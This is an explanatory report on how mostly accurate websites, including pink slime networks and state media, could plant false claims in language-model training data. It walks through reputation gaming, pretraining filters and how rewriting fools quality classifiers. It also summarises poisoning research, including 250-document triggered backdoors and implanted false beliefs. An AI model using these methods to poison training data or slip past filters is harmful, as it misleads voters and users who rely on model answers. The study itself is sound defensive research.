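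In some relationships, biased parties reveal themselves while the stakes are still low. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models a relationship in which the stakes start low and grow, although the party suspected of bias receives the advice instead of giving it. A biased party sometimes hides the bias and sometimes acts on it, so each round exposes a few of them. The operator of a mixed-content site has no similar temptation to lie in the filler, such as a page about petrol.

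Intelligence services used the same method with real informants. During the Second World War, Britain's Twenty Committee ran double agents who sent reports to Germany. According to HistoryNet, its instructions were to keep them "sufficiently well fed with accurate information" to hold the enemy's confidence. *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, by the committee's chairman, Masterman, describes the work of finding credible messages to send. The agents' reports later helped convince the Germans that the D-Day landings would come in the Pas de Calais rather than Normandy. The CIA's *Observations on Double Agent* describes Soviet services that gave up valuable information so that the other side would believe an important agent.

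These intelligence services gained credibility by giving the enemy information it could use. A German officer would have had little reason to trust an agent who reported only the price of bread. A website's operator gives up almost nothing by publishing accurate petrol prices, but an estimate that pools all the site's claims gives each price as much credit as a disclosure that harms the operator's interests.

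Websites also differ from Sobel's informant, mostly in ways that help the operator. An informant has to choose when to lie. Axelrod's *The Rational Timing of Surprise* treats this choice as a general problem for governments, which must decide whether to use a double agent or a cracked code now or save it for something more important. A website can avoid the choice by publishing false stories about a candidate and accurate petrol prices on the same day, and it can keep doing both.

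Exposure is also less certain than in Sobel's basic case, where the decision-maker learns the truth after every round. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to informants whose own information is imperfect, such as financial gurus. Because an honest guru is sometimes wrong, a dishonest one can mislead investors repeatedly without being fully found out. Honest newspapers make mistakes too, so one false story about a candidate could be a mistake. Twenty false stories would be hard to explain as mistakes, but a reader would have to compare them to notice the pattern.

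### The same weakness in reputation scores

Online marketplaces face a similar problem with sellers. eCampusOntario's *Attacks and Defences*, a chapter of an open textbook on trust, describes an attacker who earns an excellent score through many small, honest transactions and then takes the money from a huge one. Suppose a seller completes 200 honest sales at $5 each and then keeps $2,000 for goods that never arrive. The seller was honest in 99.5 per cent of transactions, but only $1,000 of the $3,000 that customers paid went towards goods they received. A score that weights each transaction by its value would expose the fraud afterwards. It would also show beforehand that the seller's $1,000 of honest trade was weak support for a $2,000 purchase.

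Claims on a website don't have prices attached in this way, so a rater who wants to give a claim about a candidate more weight than one about petrol prices has to decide how much more. Human raters decide this informally, as when NewsGuard's analysts consider whether falsehoods concern important topics.

Attackers can also exploit the way scores change over time. Sirur and Muller formally modeled the "reputation lag attack", in which somebody profits from bad behavior before their score catches up. An operator who buys an established local newspaper can benefit from a similar delay. Attackers can also repair a ruined reputation, for example by starting again under a new name, which the textbook calls whitewashing. Websites are so cheap to set up that losing one is a much lighter punishment than the one Sobel's enemy suffers.

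### Knowledge-Based Trust

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) at Google estimated the accuracy of millions of websites from the facts on their pages. They wanted a measure of quality that, unlike links, did not depend on popularity. They defined a site's accuracy as the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct, so stating few facts does not lower its accuracy.

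Sixteen programs extracted statements in three parts, such as "Barack Obama", "nationality" and "USA". The programs misread pages far more often than the pages were wrong, so the system estimated whether each page contained the statement before judging whether it was true. That judgment was circular, because a site is accurate if its statements are true, and a statement is more likely to be true if accurate sites make it. The researchers therefore gave every site a starting accuracy of 0.8, used those figures to estimate which statements were true, used the results to re-estimate each site's accuracy, and repeated the process.

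One of their examples shows how the voting works. Four pages give Obama's nationality as the USA and two give it as Kenya. If each page is right with probability 0.6 and there are ten equally likely wrong answers, a page gives any particular wrong answer with probability 0.04. Each vote therefore multiplies the support for its answer by 0.6/0.04, or 15. The USA's four votes give it a support of 50,625 and Kenya's two give it 225, while the nine answers that no page gave have a support of 1 each. The USA's share of the total is 0.995.

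By the same rule, a site with an accuracy of 0.98 multiplies the support for its answer by 490, while a site at the starting value of 0.8 multiplies it by only 40. If the invented site and one ordinary site disagreed about the candidate, the invented site's false answer would get a probability of 0.91, entirely because of its filler. Two ordinary sites that agreed with each other would outweigh it. With the topic-conditional estimate of 0.05, however, the invented site's support would count slightly against an answer.

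The real system might never have extracted the false stories, because it extracted only kinds of fact, such as nationality or date of birth, that were already listed in Freebase, a database of general knowledge. An invented scandal would often not fit any of them.

The method did well with sites that were unreliable on their main subject. Dong and colleagues looked at 15 gossip sites, 14 of which were in the top 15 per cent of websites for PageRank. The method ranked all 15 in the bottom half for accuracy.

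They also came across a relative of the filler problem. They took 100 sites with scores above 0.9 and checked ten facts from each by hand. Of these, 85 passed every test and 12 failed because too many of their facts were trivial. A site about Hindi films, for example, could earn a high score by stating for one film after another that the language was Hindi. Dong and colleagues marked such sites down in the hand check but did not correct the scores themselves. For future work they suggested ignoring facts outside a site's main topics, and giving less weight to facts that are very common or to questions that nearly always have the same answer. (They left the detection of copied material for later too, so copies of a false claim could pass for independent support.)

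These remedies would deal with the Hindi films but probably not with petrol prices. Prices vary by town and by day, so each price is a rare fact and would keep its full weight. Petrol prices are also on topic for a site that calls itself community news. The researchers' hand check judged a site's topics from its name and "About us" page, which the operator controls. The check was also weak because it drew its ten facts from the three most common kinds on each site, and on a mixed-content site those would almost certainly be filler.

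### Does a site that is right 98 per cent of the time deserve trust?

For many purposes, accurate filler should raise an estimate of reliability. Anyone who picks an article from the invented site at random should expect it to be accurate, and anyone who wants a petrol price can be even more confident. It is also usually reasonable to extend trust from one subject to another. Many errors in an ordinary newsroom come from haste or carelessness, and a newspaper that is careless about road closures is probably careless about the council too. Ratings of whole websites would be of little use if this were not roughly true.

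The site's operator has a motive to lie about the candidate but not about petrol, so the site's accuracy on petrol is poor evidence of its accuracy on the candidate. The site's average accuracy of 98 per cent also does not apply to what a voter reads after searching for the candidate's name, because that search does not return a random article.

An average over all subjects can also hide this failure in tests of AI systems. If a model trusts everything on the invented site and a tester asks it one question about each of the 1,000 articles, the model will score 98 per cent.

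Estimating reliability separately for each subject avoids the mistake but leaves less evidence for each estimate. A rater who picked the invented site's articles at random would need to read about 250 to find five about the candidate. Searching for the candidate's name would be quicker, but someone would still have to check whether each story is true, perhaps with no other coverage to compare it with. The estimate also depends on what counts as one subject, as the table shows for the invented site.

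| Statements in the group | True | Checked | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the site | 980 | 1,000 | 0.98 |
| "Town council": the candidate stories plus 60 road closures | 60 | 80 | 0.74 |
| The candidate | 0 | 20 | 0.05 |
| The candidate, after two checks | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| The candidate, before any checks | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Dong and colleagues ran into the same shortage of data. Their programs could extract only a single fact from each of more than a billion pages. The system could group facts by website, by kind of fact within a website, or by individual page. It merged any group with fewer than five facts into the next larger one, which the researchers call borrowing statistical strength. Merging improved the results when every site started at 0.8. When the researchers instead set the starting values from facts already in Freebase, merging made the system worse at separating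 true facts from false ones. The system also did not group facts by person, so even its narrowest groups would not have collected everything a site published about one candidate.

As a compromise, the rater can start its estimate for each subject from the site's overall record but limit how much that record counts. If the record counts as ten statements, 9.8 of them true, the estimate for the candidate is 0.82 after two false stories and 0.33 after 20. If it counts as only two statements, the estimates are 0.49 and 0.09. The right weight depends on how much a site's accuracy normally varies between subjects. It may vary little at an honest newspaper, but it varies widely at a mixed-content site, and the rater does not yet know which kind of site this is.

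An operator could also adapt to subject-level scoring by publishing accurate but dull items about the candidate, such as visits to school fairs. Adding 180 of them to the 20 false stories would raise the estimate from 0.05 to 0.90. Unlike petrol prices, which GasBuddy supplies, these items aren't available from a ready-made database, but a language model could write many of them from council minutes and press releases.

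## Do pretraining filters keep such sites out?

Most pretraining filters judge pages one at a time, so the invented site's 980 accurate articles don't make its 20 false ones more likely to pass. The main exception is a blocklist of addresses, which removes whole sites. The accurate articles may raise the site's rating enough to keep it, including its false articles, off the list.

Developers of leading models rarely publish how they filter their training data, as Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) complain in *Data, Data Everywhere*. The best evidence therefore comes from open datasets. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) reduced 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, to 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) used the same archive to build the DCLM-Baseline dataset. Both teams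 chose their filters by training small models on differently filtered text and comparing their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. A filter that removed false local news would do little to raise these scores.

The last column of this table is an estimate, since nobody has put a site like the invented one through these stages.

| Stage | What decides | Tests truth? | Tests ownership? | Probable effect on the invented site |
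|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | Whether the domain is on a list | Only if the list's compilers did | Only if the list's compilers did | None until somebody lists it, then all 1,000 articles go |
| Rules on form | Length, punctuation, repetition | No | No | Tidy articles pass, but price tables may fail |
| Removal of duplicates | Overlap with other pages | No | No | Most templated articles go |
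| FineWeb-Edu classifier | Predicted value for school teaching | No | No | Most articles fail, true or false |
| DCLM classifier | Likeness to chatbot answers and simple explanations | No | No | Hard to predict |

### Addresses, form and duplicates

FineWeb's blocklist covers only adult sites. A developer who wanted to exclude unreliable news could use a list such as *CRED-1* (2026), which combines two public lists into one of 2,672 low-credibility domains. One of those lists uses Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, so the filter would depend partly on that organisation's judgments about truth and transparency. But a list covers only sites that someone has already examined. CopyCop, the Russian operation behind Dougan's imitation newspapers, added at least 200 sites in about six months of 2025, and any list would have lacked them at first.

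FineWeb next filters pages by their form, dropping a page if no more than 12 per cent of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10 per cent of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least two-thirds of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. These rules remove menus, keyword lists and broken text, but a false article written in ordinary paragraphs passes all three.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested rules of this kind on web pages with planted comments. Its pipeline copied parts of the pipeline behind Dolma 3, another open dataset. A substantial share of the pages with planted comments survived each stage. The filters assess each page as a whole, so accurate text can help planted text get through when both are on the same page, but not when they are on separate pages of the same site.

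Removing duplicates did not affect whether those comments survived, but it could matter a great deal for a site full of templates. FineWeb uses a method called MinHash, which computes 112 numbers from all the runs of five consecutive words on a page. The more runs two pages share, the more of their numbers match. The method divides the numbers into 14 batches of eight and counts two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any batch. If the pages share a fraction *s* of their runs, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is 77 per cent at *s* = 0.75 and 5 per cent at *s* = 0.5.

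The average article in NELA-PS, the large collection of pink slime text, is 134 words long, which gives 130 runs. Suppose two petrol stories come from the same template and differ in a few widely spaced words. Each changed word alters five runs. The software would match the stories 99 per cent of the time if two words differed, about 71 per cent if four did, and only 2 per cent if ten did. But if one story matches a second and the second matches a third, all three count as duplicates, so thousands of petrol stories could still end up in one group. The software keeps one randomly chosen page from each group and deletes the rest.

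FineWeb removes duplicates within each of its 96 snapshots but not across them, so a page can reappear every time the crawler revisits it. Penedo and colleagues first tried removing duplicates across the whole archive, but the results were disappointing. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of the text they kept was worse than the 90% they removed, with more advertisements and keyword lists. Text is evidently not better just because it has no copies elsewhere.

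### How the quality classifiers work

The strictest stage is usually a classifier. Penedo and colleagues built one to create FineWeb-Edu, a smaller dataset of educational text drawn from FineWeb. They first used Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to score 460,000 FineWeb pages from 0 to 5. Running so large a model on all of FineWeb would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller one to predict the scores from the text, using 410,000 of the scored pages and keeping the rest for testing. They then scored every FineWeb page with the small model, rounded the scores to whole numbers, and kept pages with at least 3. That left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 per cent of the original.

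Llama 3 awarded the points one at a time. A page earned the first point for some basic information relevant to educational topics, the third for being coherent and suitable for use in schools, and the fifth for being outstanding material for teaching children. None of the five criteria mentions accuracy or evidence, and the instructions include an extract from the page but not its address. The small model also handles at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, so the rest of a long article may not affect its score. Researchers still use these instructions. *TBDFiltering* (2026), for example, combined them with a different way of selecting pages.

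A story about petrol prices would probably score 0 or 1, and a false story about a council candidate would probably not score much higher. FineWeb-Edu should therefore exclude most of the invented site, but it would exclude most of an honest local newspaper for the same reason. A false article about history or health that is laid out like a lesson would be more likely to pass the filter.

Li and colleagues trained the DCLM-Baseline classifier to tell good examples from random web pages, without using scores from a language model. They used fastText, a simple and very fast program that looks at words and pairs of words. The good examples, about 200,000 in all, came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers for training chatbots, and from high-scoring posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The pipeline keeps the 10 per cent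 of pages that most resemble these examples. An article that explained an invented scandal in plain steps might score well, whereas a list of prices probably would not.

Li and colleagues also tried a signal from outside the text, keeping the 20 per cent of pages with the highest PageRank. Models trained on those pages averaged 26.1 on a set of tests where random guessing scores 0. The average was 27.5 without any such filter and 30.2 with fastText. Links from other sites are harder for an operator to control than wording, but the developers had no reason to keep a filter that lowered their scores. (Their experiment does not reveal whether it removed more unreliable sites than reliable ones.)

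All these classifiers score how closely a page resembles examples that a developer has chosen as good. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, say that they have no ground truth for quality and use the word only for pages that a classifier scores well. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter used for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. The filter separated books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random web text, and its scores did not align with ratings of whether news sources are factual. Newer filters also learn from examples that nobody selected for truth in news.

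Some developers may start to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested individual filters that kept between 13 and 50 per cent of the text, and reports that a large enough model did better when trained for long enough on the unfiltered text. The best result came from a model with about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the finding may not carry over to the largest models. If it does, and developers filter less, more of the invented site's filler and planted claims would enter the training data.

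### Facts in an encyclopaedia's style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much style alone changes a classifier's score. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages to read like Wikipedia articles, with instructions to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new and stay close to the original length. Three classifiers then scored both versions of each page. One was FineWeb-Edu's, and the other two were Nvidia's, trained on scores from different language models.

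| Classifier | Mean score before | Mean score after | Rejected pages that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7 per cent for FineWeb-Edu, but the body gives 6. The higher figure may belong to the Mixtral classifier. FineWeb-Edu's average changed least, but with a stricter threshold of 4 it still wrongly let through about 1 per cent of the rewritten pages.

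One page was a customer's account of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it. Its score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which would pass after FineWeb's procedure rounded it up. The score of a page that was already a lesson on binary code barely changed.

Some of the error comes from the language model that supplies the training scores. Students who scored 100 documents by the same criteria gave them 0.77 points less on average than a later version of Llama did. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose documents whose scores changed greatly when the text was rewritten, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary pages.

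The experiment shows that an operator could improve a page's chances of passing by changing its style, without making it more accurate or useful. The operators of DC Weekly already had a language model rewriting their stories, so asking for an encyclopaedic tone would have added almost nothing to their costs. The gain would be modest, though, since more than nine in ten of the rejected pages still failed after rewriting. Because the experiment did not check whether the pages were true, it does not show that false articles pass more easily than true ones, or that classifiers let in mixed-content sites in particular.

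### When filters remove the filler

Filters can also discard accurate articles and keep the planted ones. Suppose 900 of the invented site's 980 accurate articles come from three templates, and deduplication keeps only one article from each. If the 20 false articles are all worded differently, the site would have 103 articles left, and the false ones would make up 19 per cent of them instead of 2 per cent.

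Real networks would not always follow this pattern. Pink slime text is highly repetitive, but some of the repeated text is political. Metric Media's 143 stories about absentee ballots in Georgia also came from a template, so the software might reduce them to one. CopyCop's articles would probably be kept more often, because a language model that rewrites a story leaves few runs of five words unchanged.

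Rules on form may have a similar effect on data stories. The developers of TildeOpen, a language model for European languages, drop any page on which more than 11 per cent of the characters are digits. That rule could easily remove a table of petrol prices but would keep a false story about a candidate's past. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) includes a classifier for templated content, but in practice it removes mainly advertising, so it may keep school enrolment figures.

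Quality classifiers can also favour politics over routine local material. FineWeb-Edu contains a larger share of text on history, culture and politics than FineWeb does, and a smaller share on business and places. Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of the GPT-3 filter on 10,000 opinion articles from American high school newspapers. Articles entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, after allowing for length and the use of pronouns. Doubling an article's length added another 9 points. A long political article written like newspaper copy would therefore tend to score higher on such a filter than a short notice about road closures, regardless of who owns the site.

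Filtering out the petrol stories would not necessarily make a language model rely less on the remaining articles, because training does not normally involve a running score for each website. But anyone who estimated the make-up of a corpus from that of the original sites could be badly wrong.

### Which sites let crawlers in

A filter can only select from pages that a crawler has collected, and reliable newspapers increasingly use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, although earlier studies found that the main AI companies mostly comply.

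*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, sorted by Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. Among sites with a working robots.txt file, 60.0 per cent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, against 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23 per cent in September 2023. In May 2025, 48 per cent of reputable sites and 3 per cent of misinformation sites barred Common Crawl's crawler, which supplies FineWeb and DCLM.

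Sites can also block a crawler at the server by sending it an error instead of the page. The two groups were closer here, with about a quarter of each blocking ClaudeBot, one of Anthropic's crawlers. The difference in robots.txt files may therefore overstate the difference in what crawlers receive. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine training data, and they studied sites with poor ratings, which pink slime sites may not yet have.

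In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that among 3,668 news outlets, 58.0 per cent of politically neutral ones barred OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6 per cent of left-leaning and 4.1 per cent of right-leaning ones. Among the same outlets, 55.4 per cent of those with high factual ratings barred the crawler, compared with 3.7 per cent of those with low ratings.

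In FineWeb itself, text from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46 per cent of tokens in 2020 to 0.26 per cent in 2025. The paper also reports that hyperpartisan material grew, but its figures range from 12 to 55 per cent, for different groupings and periods. For some of these figures, a site counts as "hyperpartisan" if mostly Democrats or mostly Republicans shared it on Twitter. Word pairs typical of the left-leaning group include "NIH" with "grants" and "Yale" with "student", so the category seems to include research and university pages. The fall in highly rated news is the clearer result, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that crawler restrictions caused it.

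Two things soften the effect of newspapers blocking crawlers. Old snapshots still contain pages collected before a newspaper blocked them, and over 20 per cent of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from pages that sites now bar Common Crawl from collecting. Large companies can also buy access, and the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal let in OpenAI's crawlers while barring others. Developers without such deals stand to lose the most, especially in coverage of recent events. They would not see the loss in FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores, because the share of FineWeb that scores 3 or more has risen slightly since 2022.

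### State media in filtered text

The largest count of this kind covers state media. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) matched the addresses of state-owned and state-influenced outlets against FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2. They found 118 million articles in the filtered text, or 58 million after removing copies that recur between snapshots. Without a matching count for the unfiltered crawl, the share that the filters removed cannot be calculated from these figures.

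State media supplied 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian ones. In English, the share was 0.36 per cent in 2013, peaked at about 0.6 per cent in 2017 and had fallen to 0.19 per cent by 2025. These figures include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. In Uyghur, outlets whose governments control their editorial line produced 58.5 per cent of the state media pages, or about a tenth of all the Uyghur text.

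Within the small English share, controlled outlets produced 39 per cent of the state media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last jump, in 2024, to publishers opting out of crawling. The number of pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less.

Most of these outlets do not hide who owns them, and many of their articles are accurate, so they are a poor stand-in for the falsehoods and concealment on mixed-content sites. They do show that millions of pages with a known state owner can pass standard filters, even though a public database lists those owners. Sites with concealed owners would be no easier to filter out.

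### Filtering for propaganda on purpose

TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages, is an exception. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how its developers tried to keep Russian propaganda out of the training data. They first removed pages from blacklisted domains, including sites that authorities such as Latvia's media regulator had restricted. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so they used a program to sort that text into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

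The blacklist removes text by source and the second step removes it by subject, but neither checks individual claims. Deleting whole subjects must also have removed accurate reports about the war and honest works of history, and the paper doesn't estimate how much of the deleted text was false. That loss may be acceptable to a developer who mainly wants a model to write good Latvian or Estonian.

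The approach would work less well against small disguised sites. Bergmanis and colleagues looked for unwanted sources among the 300 most frequent domains in each language, and a network that spreads its output over a thousand obscure sites might never appear there. The subject filter covered only Russian, while Dougan's imitation newspapers publish in English for American readers.

*JT-Safe* (2025) describes a broader subject filter that removes political material, pornography, advertising and illegal content. On the invented site, it might delete the 20 false articles and keep the petrol prices. It would also delete every accurate article about the same candidate, so the model would have learned nothing in training that could help it check a false claim that later appears in its search results.

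### How much pink slime text gets in

No published study appears to have counted pink slime domains in an open training corpus, though doing so would be fairly simple. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) counted the text in C4, an older dataset, by website, and the state media researchers used much the same approach. A count of pink slime domains could start from the list of 1,093 outlets that Horne and Gruppi compiled.

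Their collection allows a rough estimate for now. About 7.9 million articles of 134 words each come to 1.1 billion words, or some 1.4 billion tokens. If every article had entered FineWeb once, they would make up about 0.01 per cent of it. Repeated crawling could raise that figure, and removing duplicates would probably lower it a good deal. The estimate doesn't show what a model would learn from so small a share, and an average over 15 trillion tokens is a poor guide to any one subject. If only the invented site had written about the council candidate, the corpus would contain nothing else on that person.

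## Does a mostly accurate site make a model believe its planted claims?

It might, but no published experiment appears to have tested this directly. Researchers have shown that a language model can learn during training that one source is more dependable than another, and that it then absorbs new statements from that source more readily. They did so with artificial sources and fairly small models. Other experiments suggest that a source's credibility matters less than how often a claim appears in the training text and whether other text contradicts it. ("Believe" is shorthand here. A model believes a claim if it answers questions as though the claim were true.)

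### Learning to trust a tag

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) reports the central experiment. In implicit meta-learning, a model learns which kinds of text to learn more from without being given that task.

The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random aliases. The training text consisted of definitions, each linking an alias to a person, and questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings.

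Suppose the tags are "kovrin" and "dusmel". One definition reads "kovrin xyz Cleopatra", and a separate text says that xyz was a queen. All the kovrin definitions fit the answers in this way. Another definition reads "dusmel abc Socrates", but a separate text says that abc lived in the UK. All the dusmel definitions are wrong like this. A model will therefore predict the answers better if it uses the kovrin definitions and ignores the dusmel ones.

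The researchers then trained the same model on new definitions, such as "kovrin bgn Darwin" and "dusmel qwe Curie", without any questions. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. Yet when asked about the new aliases, the model gave answers that fitted the definitions more often if those definitions had carried the reliable tag.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who averaged their main results over 20 runs, call the differences "small but significant". The effect first became noticeable in a model with a billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in other model families, including Llama 2.

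In a variation closer to a mixed-content site, the researchers made some of the reliable tag's definitions false and some of the unreliable tag's true. When each tag was right half the time, the tags made no difference. When the reliable tag was right 95 per cent of the time and the unreliable tag was wrong 95 per cent of the time, the model absorbed the reliable tag's false definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones. This happened even though the training text also contained answers that contradicted those false definitions.

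The invented site, with 98 per cent of its articles accurate, has a slightly better record than that tag. But few websites are wrong 95 per cent of the time, so the comparison is generous. Adding filler helps an operator only if a good record works better than no record, and the results on this conflict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried a tag that the model had never seen. The model did better with the new tag than with the reliable one when they asked directly who was behind each alias, a result they could not explain. But it did better with the reliable tag when they trained it on everything in a single stage.

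The false definitions in this experiment were also about randomly chosen people rather than a single subject. A model could in principle learn that a site is reliable on petrol but not on one council candidate, though it would need other text about the candidate to do so.

The researchers also tried to use the model's internal activity to identify which tag had introduced an alias, but they couldn't with their usual word order. Although the tag had affected how strongly the model learned a definition, the model apparently kept no usable record of the tag. If the same happens with websites, a model could repeat a planted claim without being able to trace it to the site.

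### Page addresses in training text

Real websites do not tag every statement. The nearest equivalent is the page's address, which developers usually leave out of the training text. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that models must therefore distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style. The invented site's false articles resemble both its filler and the articles in thousands of honest local newspapers. Without addresses, those newspapers probably contribute more than the site's own filler to any credibility the model gives the false articles.

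Adding web addresses to the training text could change this. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on one-eighth useful text and seven-eighths junk. When the junk resembled random facts, the models stored much less of the useful knowledge. When each useful piece began with a special symbol, as it might with a domain name, the models recovered much of the loss. With the symbol and 300 exposures to each useful piece, they stored knowledge as efficiently as models that had seen each piece 100 times with no junk. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can detect which domains are rich in knowledge and learn from them first.

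Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that being "useful" depended on how often text about a subject appeared. Even a falsehood would have counted as useful if the text repeated it often enough.

Later studies used real addresses. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put the domain name above each document for the first 90 per cent of training and used plain text for the rest, because models that had always seen addresses did worse without them. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared addresses with two other labels, educational quality scores and descriptions of topic and format, and found that only addresses sped up training. A model trained with them on 60 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Such labels may also have a drawback, since *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*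 (2025) found that models trained with them on artificial languages did worse on short prompts.

These gains suggest that a site's address carries information that a quality score does not, though that information could be about the site's subject or style rather than its accuracy. The studies measured general performance, not whether a model believed a false claim because of the site it came from.

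### Could filler strengthen a planted claim?

If the training text includes addresses, and a site's accurate articles help a model predict other text, the model might learn to absorb whatever appears under that address, including the planted claims. This is an inference. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested it directly by keeping the planted claims the same and varying the amount of accurate material from the same source.

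*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) gives the idea some indirect support. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) an existing model on documents about many false facts, with each fact in a special marker at the top of its document. They wanted the model to accept any new false fact that appeared in the marker. This worked only partly, but the model accepted new facts more often as the number of training facts grew. Much like the reliable tag, the marker had appeared in training with text that agreed with it.

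The kind of accurate content used as filler would also matter. The reliable tag worked because its definitions helped the model predict answers elsewhere. The price of petrol in one town on one day helps it predict very little. News copied from the Associated Press would probably make a site seem more reliable to the model, because many other pages describe the same events.

The evidence against the inference comes from experiments with larger models. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on documents that presented false facts as true. They varied whether the people and institutions in the documents were well known and credible, invented but believable, or missing. This made no difference to how far the model accepted the facts. If its earlier training had taught the model to learn more from respected institutions, the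 documents with well-known, credible ones should have worked best. They normally used 40,000 documents for each fact, which may have hidden a small effect. An institution named in an article also differs from the site that publishes it.

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation neglect*, found that models learned false claims despite much blunter warnings. They fine-tuned a 397-billion-parameter model on documents containing absurd claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the Olympic 100 metres in 2024. The model's average rate of belief in the claims rose from 2.5 to 92.4 per cent, and it still rose to 88.6 per cent when the documents began and ended with statements that the story was false. According to *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a press account of the research, beliefs also persisted when the documents appeared to come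 from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. If a model learns claims even from a source that looks unreliable, it may also learn them from a respectable-looking site that has no accurate filler.

Models favour some named sources over others when they answer. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan et al., 2026) says that how these preferences arise in training still needs investigation.

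### How much false text does it take?

The best-known figure comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025), which showed that 250 documents were enough to plant a *triggered behaviour*, in which the model produced garbled text whenever a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. The attack worked in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

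A model can learn an odd response to a rare phrase without contradicting anything else in its training text, but a false claim about a well-known person has to compete with everything else people have written about that person. So even if 250 pages can teach a model the odd response, they may not be enough to make it believe the false claim.

Beliefs about facts seem to need more text. Slocum and colleagues usually saw them emerge between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens, and less plausible facts needed more. If the invented site's 20 false articles are as short as the average pink slime article, they total about 3,500 tokens. Even if all 20 appeared in each of FineWeb's 96 snapshots, they would make up only about 340,000 of its 15 trillion tokens. Slocum and colleagues diluted their false documents far less, mixing them with an equal number of ordinary web pages.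 But a claim about an unknown candidate might be easier to implant than many of their facts, because it wouldn't have to displace something the model already knew.

A small share of training data can still have an effect when it concentrates on one field. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues trained a model on data that was 0.001 per cent medical misinformation. Harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8 per cent, while scores on standard language tests did not change. All the pink slime articles in Horne and Gruppi's collection might make up ten times that share of FineWeb, but most are filler.

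Slanted text can mislead a model even without a false number. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied a misleading claim from Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Models trained on the false posts generated claims that people had been arrested for arson even when they did not reproduce the inflated number of arrests. Tian and Rizoiu then varied the number and the wording separately. Models trained on the misleading wording still generated claims of arrests when the text gave the uninflated number, 24. Metric Media's stories about absentee ballots in Georgia also relied on a misleading suggestion, so checking only whether a model repeats a false figure could miss their influence.

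### State media in Chinese training text

The fullest evidence that media operators already influence models concerns governments. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for documents that shared long passages with articles the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found over 3.1 million, which was 1.64 per cent of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was about 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword.

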